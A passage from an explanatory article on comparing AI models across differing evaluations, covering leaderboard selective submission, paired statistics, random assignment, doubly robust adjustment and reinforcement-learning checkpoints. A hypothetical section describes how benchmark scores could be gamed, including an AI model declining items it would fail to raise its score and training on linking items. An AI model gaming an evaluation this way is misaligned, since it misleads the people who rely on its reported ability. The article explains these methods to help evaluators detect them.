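LMArena replied that every developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. It also said that new votes after release soon remove any benefit from a lucky private test, and that ArenaHard is a separate benchmark from the live ranking. New votes do remove the benefit of luck, but a developer that tries 27 versions can also find the one that voters like best, and new votes will not remove that advantage.

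Meta's case shows how large the advantage can be. The version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered in April 2025 was tuned for conversation and took second place. The publicly downloadable version later came 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected, and changed the rules.

LMArena has since begun adjusting its ratings for length and formatting by default, so long and heavily formatted answers gain less. It has also become a company, now called Arena, that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. More money therefore depends on the ranking than when Singh and colleagues wrote.

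### How a developer could exploit a difficulty adjustment

Selective submission is well documented, but the examples below are hypothetical. They are inferred from how the calculations work and use invented numbers.

A developer could gain by choosing when to submit. Suppose a leaderboard uses new items each month, and the error in its difficulty adjustment varies from month to month with an SD of 2 points. A developer who enters every month for six months and advertises the best result will gain about 2.5 points on average. The developer may not need to enter six times, because if the adjusted scores of several frozen AI models all rise in one month, that month's adjustment probably inflates scores, and the developer could enter then. On ForecastBench, a developer can also gain by looking up a newer market price than the one supplied.

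An AI model could also decline items, as a surgeon can decline patients. Suppose it would solve 70 of 100 items that all have the same estimated difficulty. If it declines 20 of the 30 it would have failed, and the evaluator excludes those 20 as missing, its score rises from 70% to 87.5%. Adjusting for difficulty cannot correct this, because the declined items have the same estimated difficulty as the rest.

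Influencing which items count as hard would be closer to upcoding. Suppose 20 AI models each score 60% on two sets of items, S and T. A developer then enters five small AI models that score 60% on S but only 20% on T. Adjusting with two-way fixed effects would now count T as 8 points harder than S, so an AI model that answered only T gains 8 points relative to one that answered only S. The small models need not fail on purpose, since they may be bad at the subject T covers. If the top AI models all answered both sets, adding the small models would not change their order.

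Training on the linking items is harder to spot. Suppose an evaluator includes 20 items from last year's test in a new test of 200 to put both years on one scale. Ten equally good AI models take it. Nine of them score 60% on the old items and 50% on the new ones. The tenth has trained on the old items, so it scores 90% on those and 50% on the new ones. On average, the new items look 13 points harder than the old ones, when the true difference is 10.

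| | Old items | New items | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good AI model from last year | 60% | – | 60.0 |
| Each of the nine others | 60% | 50% | 62.7 |
| AI model trained on the old items | 90% | 50% | 65.7 |

The AI model that trained on the old items scores 3 points higher than the other nine and 5.7 points higher than last year's model. The other nine also score 2.7 points higher than last year's model, though they are no better than it was. Their developers would have little reason to complain, and anyone who followed the adjusted scores would conclude that the whole field had improved.

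## How should two AI models or checkpoints be compared when their prompts differed?

The evaluator should rerun both systems on the same set of items, if still possible. Adjusting scores from old records is the last resort, because it works only if the records include everything that influenced both the score and which system got which item.

| Order of preference | Method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
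| 1 | Run both systems on the same items | Both are still available, and the test conditions match |
| 2 | Assign new requests at random | Chance alone decides which system gets a request |
| 3 | Compare results on secret items that both systems answered at different times | The items have not leaked, and the evaluator can detect changes in the test |
| 4 | Adjust recorded results | The records are complete, and both systems received every kind of item |

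### Paired differences on the same items

With shared items, the evaluator can subtract one system's score from the other's on each item and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of that average:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two systems' scores across items, which is positive if they tend to score low on the same items. Suppose both systems succeed on about 70% of 1,000 items. Each average then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 points. If each system answered different items, the gap between the averages would have a standard error of about 2.0 points. If both answered the same items and the correlation were 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall to about 1.4 points. Getting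 that precision from separate items would take about 2,000 items for each system.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of AI models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The formula gives this value when $\rho$ is 0.5 and the two success rates are equal. But the benefit of pairing varies. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) studied how distorted images affect accuracy and found that pairing removed about two thirds of the variance for digital distortions and almost none for the most extreme re-photographed images.

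Repeated attempts at each question also help, because randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 problems. Wang calculates that a score gap on it must typically reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, or 8 points with pairing. Combining pairing with averaging over many attempts lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

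The standard error should be larger when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error in Miller's data from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A mixed model with a random effect for each passage can make the same correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the two methods agree if questions are equally correlated within every passage, so a large disagreement suggests that the correlations are unequal.

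Models must be tested under the same conditions, as well as on the same items. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes running the same models on the same forecasting questions through two harnesses, the software that lets a model search and use tools. GPT-5.5's error score improved by 0.009 in its developer's harness, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at the same effort setting. FutureSearch's own system led the best single model by only 0.010, so a change of harness could account for a lead of that size.

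### When a rerun fails

A rerun is impossible if the developer has withdrawn one of the systems, and it can also fail because the world has changed. FutureSearch points out that nobody can repeat last quarter's live forecasts with an older prompt, because the news has since changed. The company instead tests its system on 1,907 questions with known answers, each paired with web pages saved before the answer came out. One pass takes hours and costs about $2,000. If a model was trained after the events, its training data may include the answers, as with old ForecastBench questions.

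Agent tasks, in which each step depends on the last, can be rerun if the evaluator can reset the environment. Both systems then start from the same state and deal with the consequences of their own actions. A conversation with a person can't be reset this way. Suppose a user asked system A for a household budget, A forgot the rent, and the user's next message pointed this out. Sending that message to system B, which had included the rent, would test B on a complaint about a mistake it didn't make. Another AI model could play the user, but the result would depend on how closely that model behaved like a real user.

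### Random assignment of new requests

If both systems are still in service, the evaluator can randomly assign each new conversation to one of them. On average, this balances everything else that affects the score, including the user's skill and factors nobody recorded, so the raw averages are a fair comparison. Miller notes that the unpaired formula also works when two evaluators test different random samples of the same benchmark.

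The evaluator should randomly assign whole conversations or users to each system, because a system that took over halfway through a conversation would inherit the other's mistakes. Some users may switch back to the system they prefer. The evaluator should still count them in the group they were assigned to, because the people who switch are not a random sample.

Random assignment needs more data than a paired test. With success rates near 70%, each system would need about 8,200 independent requests for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. A paired test would need half as many items if the two systems' scores on the same items had a correlation of 0.5.

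Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose a way to get more from a small experiment. The evaluator uses conversations in which the AI model was assigned at random to learn how people score a given response to a given request. The evaluator then runs each model on stored requests and applies that scoring rule to the new responses. A rule learned from ordinary logs could be wrong, because a user who likes concise prose may choose a concise model and also rate it generously.

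The method requires that the new responses resemble ones that people scored in the experiment, and that each exchange consist of a single request and response. In longer conversations, what the AI model writes depends on the user in ways that the first request does not capture. Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of estimating the scoring rule, most of which used ordinary logs to improve precision, and none was best in every case.

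### Secret items shared over time

An evaluator who expects to lose access to an AI model can give every system the same secret set of items and save all the responses. Later systems can then answer the same items, which allows a paired comparison with a model that is no longer available.

The test itself may have changed in the meantime. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, report that an update to their test software made one of their scores more lenient after August 2026. The evaluator can correct for a change in marking by marking the saved responses again. For changes in instructions, tools or time limits, a frozen AI model can again serve as the control. Here is an invented example:

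| Score on the secret items | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn AI model | 62% | – |
| Old AI model, still available | 58% | 61% |
| New AI model | – | 71% |

The new AI model scores 9 points higher than the withdrawn one. But the old AI model's score rose by 3 points even though the model hadn't changed, so the best estimate of the lead is 6 points. With only 200 items, the comparison would be inconclusive, because the standard error of that estimate is about 4 points, assuming correlations of 0.5 between different AI models and 0.7 between two runs of the same one.

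Keeping the test items secret is difficult because the developer of a hosted AI model receives them whenever somebody tests it. The evaluator can add new items of the same kind each year and compare results on the old and new ones. If a system's lead over the others is much larger on the old items, it may have been trained on them.

### Adjusting recorded results

When only the records of past runs are left, the simplest adjustment is stratification, which compares the systems within each kind of item and then combines the results, as in direct standardisation. A regression can adjust for more item traits at once. It predicts how system A would have scored on every item, including those given to B, and averages the predictions.

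The evaluator can instead weight each response by one divided by the chance of assignment, as in the earlier router example. If nobody recorded those chances, the evaluator has to estimate them. The doubly robust method combines regression and weighting. It starts with the regression's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

$$\text{A's adjusted score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(x_i) + \frac{T_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(x_i)\big)}{\hat e(x_i)}\right]$$

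The sum covers all $n$ items, whichever system received them. For an item with recorded traits $x_i$, $\hat m(x_i)$ is A's predicted score and $\hat e(x_i)$ is the estimated chance that A received the item. $T_i$ is 1 if A received it and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is A's actual score. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses this formula for AI evaluations with missing responses. With enough data, the formula gives the right answer if either the predicted scores or the estimated chances are right.

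In the router example, the stronger AI model received 500 of the 1,000 prompts, 100 easy and 400 hard. Its raw average was 66%, compared with 75% on the even mix of easy and hard prompts.

| Predicted scores | Estimated chances | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Right (90% and 60%) | Right (20% and 80%) | 75% |
| Wrong (66% for every prompt) | Right (20% and 80%) | 75% |
| Right (90% and 60%) | Wrong (50% for every prompt) | 75% |
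| Wrong (66% for every prompt) | Wrong (50% for every prompt) | 66% |

In the second row, scores were higher than predicted on the easy prompts and lower on the hard ones. Weighting those errors raises the prediction from 66% to 75%. In the last row, the errors cancel out and the bias remains.

The name "doubly robust" can give people too much confidence, because the method's score predictions and assignment probabilities both rely on the same recorded traits. If the records leave out something that affected both the score and which model got the prompt, the predictions and the probabilities will both be wrong.

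Small chances also make the result noisy. If A had a 1% chance of receiving an item, its response gets a weight of 100 and can dominate the average. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which evaluates advertising systems that kept no record of these chances, estimates the weights from the data and caps them. A cap reduces the noise but restores some of the bias. In the router example, capping the weights at 2 would give a weighted average of 69%, closer to the raw 66% than to the correct 75%.

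If A never received a certain kind of item, its chance of receiving one is zero, so the weight is undefined. A regression will still produce a prediction, but only by assuming that the pattern from other items also holds for the missing kind. Suppose the router had sent the stronger model no easy prompts. Its 60% success rate on hard prompts would put its average on the even mix between 30% and 80%. The weaker model averages 57.5% on that mix, so the stronger one leads if it can solve more than 55% of the easy prompts. It very likely can, given that it solves 60% of the hard ones, but this is a judgement that the records cannot confirm. The evaluator could also compare the two models only on hard prompts and limit the conclusion to those.

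### Checkpoints in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the prompts often get harder because the training method filters them. In a common method, the AI model answers each prompt several times, and training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. If the responses are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DAPO* (2025) therefore drops such prompts and draws others until the batch is full. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar filter in the training of a major open model.

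As the AI model improves, the filter removes prompts that have become easy and lets in ones that used to be too hard. This invented example has three equal groups of prompts and a filter that keeps those with success rates between 20% and 80%:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 50% (kept) | 95% (dropped) |
| Medium prompts | 10% (dropped) | 50% (kept) |
| Hard prompts | 0% (dropped) | 5% (dropped) |
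| Average reward on the kept prompts | 50% | 50% |
| Score on a fixed set with equal shares of all three | 20% | 50% |

The training reward is flat although the AI model now solves far more problems.

In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) documented this pattern in a small AI model learning maths. They used the same 20% to 80% limits, saved the filtered batches and gave them to several checkpoints. The checkpoint in training failed about half the time throughout, but later batches were harder for the fixed checkpoints from before and after training. Meanwhile, the AI model's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 20.2% to 29.8%.

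Other training methods change the difficulty on purpose. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) adds 500 programming problems every 100 steps, chosen from those that the current model failed in all 16 attempts. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to write tasks that the first model will solve about half the time, and the first model still improved on five outside benchmarks. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), 443 more prompts had become too easy to teach the model anything by step 80, while accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition had risen from 22% to 33%.

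Hints have a similar effect. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trains AI models on problems they could not solve in 64 attempts, and at first includes part of the solution in the prompt. The reward therefore depends on how much help the prompt contains, so the paper warns against comparing training rewards across methods. It instead tests every method on the same 200 problems, without hints, every ten steps.

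Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. Suppose half the prompts are maths and half are tool-use tasks. If 60% of the maths prompts and 20% of the tool-use prompts get mixed results, maths makes up 75% of what remains after filtering. If those rates later swap, its share drops to 25%, even though half the original prompts are still maths. Raj and colleagues could not reconstruct the mix their model had trained on, because their logs did not record which prompts were discarded.

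Developers can usually avoid difficulty adjustment here, since they have the weights and can run every saved checkpoint on one fixed, held-out set of items. The set should include items too hard for the early checkpoints, or it will stop showing progress. Developers can also log the average reward before filtering, which in the invented example would have risen from 20% to 50%, like the score on the fixed set. But an AI model may memorise prompts it sees repeatedly in training, so the held-out set is safer.

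Small differences between training runs still need a paired analysis. Wang compared two runs that started from the same checkpoint on 500 programming tasks. The gap was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, and 3.5 after averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints. This averaging assumes that ability barely changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Wang warns that a smooth training curve can look more conclusive than it is, because every point on it comes from the same questions.

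Even with a fixed set of prompts, evaluators can misread why a score rose. In one run, Raj and colleagues saw a 34.8-point gain on a maths benchmark. The share of responses that put the final answer in a box, as the marking software expected, rose from 55% to 92%. Accuracy among the boxed answers barely changed, from 91% to 93%, and the increase in boxing accounted for 33.1 points of the gain. Some of the earlier unboxed answers may have been correct, but nobody re-marked them.

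The fixed set also needs to cover skills that training did not reward. In the same run, the score rose 11.7 points on an English reading test and fell 19.3 points on a version of that test in Indian languages.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to see how much of a gap depends on the adjustment. For X and Y, the AI models in the first worked example, a report could look like this:

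| What to report | X and Y |
|---|---|
| Each system's case mix | X: 80 easy and 20 hard prompts; Y: 20 easy and 80 hard |
| Overlap | No prompts in common, but both systems received both kinds |
| Results under several specifications | Raw averages: X leads by 21 points. Even mix: Y leads by 7.5. X's mix: Y leads by 6. Y's mix: Y leads by 9 |
| Uncertainty | On the even mix, the 95% interval runs from X leading by 6 points to Y leading by 21 |

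Y leads under all three adjustments, but 100 prompts per system are too few to show that Y is better. The three results all reweight the same four success rates, so they are not independent evidence.

That interval treats the labels "easy" and "hard" as correct. When the evaluator has estimated the difficulties, the interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates. In the earlier linking example, B's adjusted lead over A was 10 points, with a standard error of about 9 points. Treating the difficulty of the hard set as exactly known would reduce the standard error to 6 and make the lead seem much more certain than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by repeatedly resampling the recorded items, re-estimating the difficulties and the gap each time, and reporting how much the gap varies. A multilevel statistical model, such as those Luettgau and colleagues describe, can include both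 kinds of uncertainty in a single calculation.

Miller also recommends reporting the number of items, the number of groups of related items and the correlation between the two systems' scores. NIST asks evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical model. If evaluators also publish each item's score, using code numbers for secret items, others can make a paired comparison with a later system even after the developer has withdrawn the first one.
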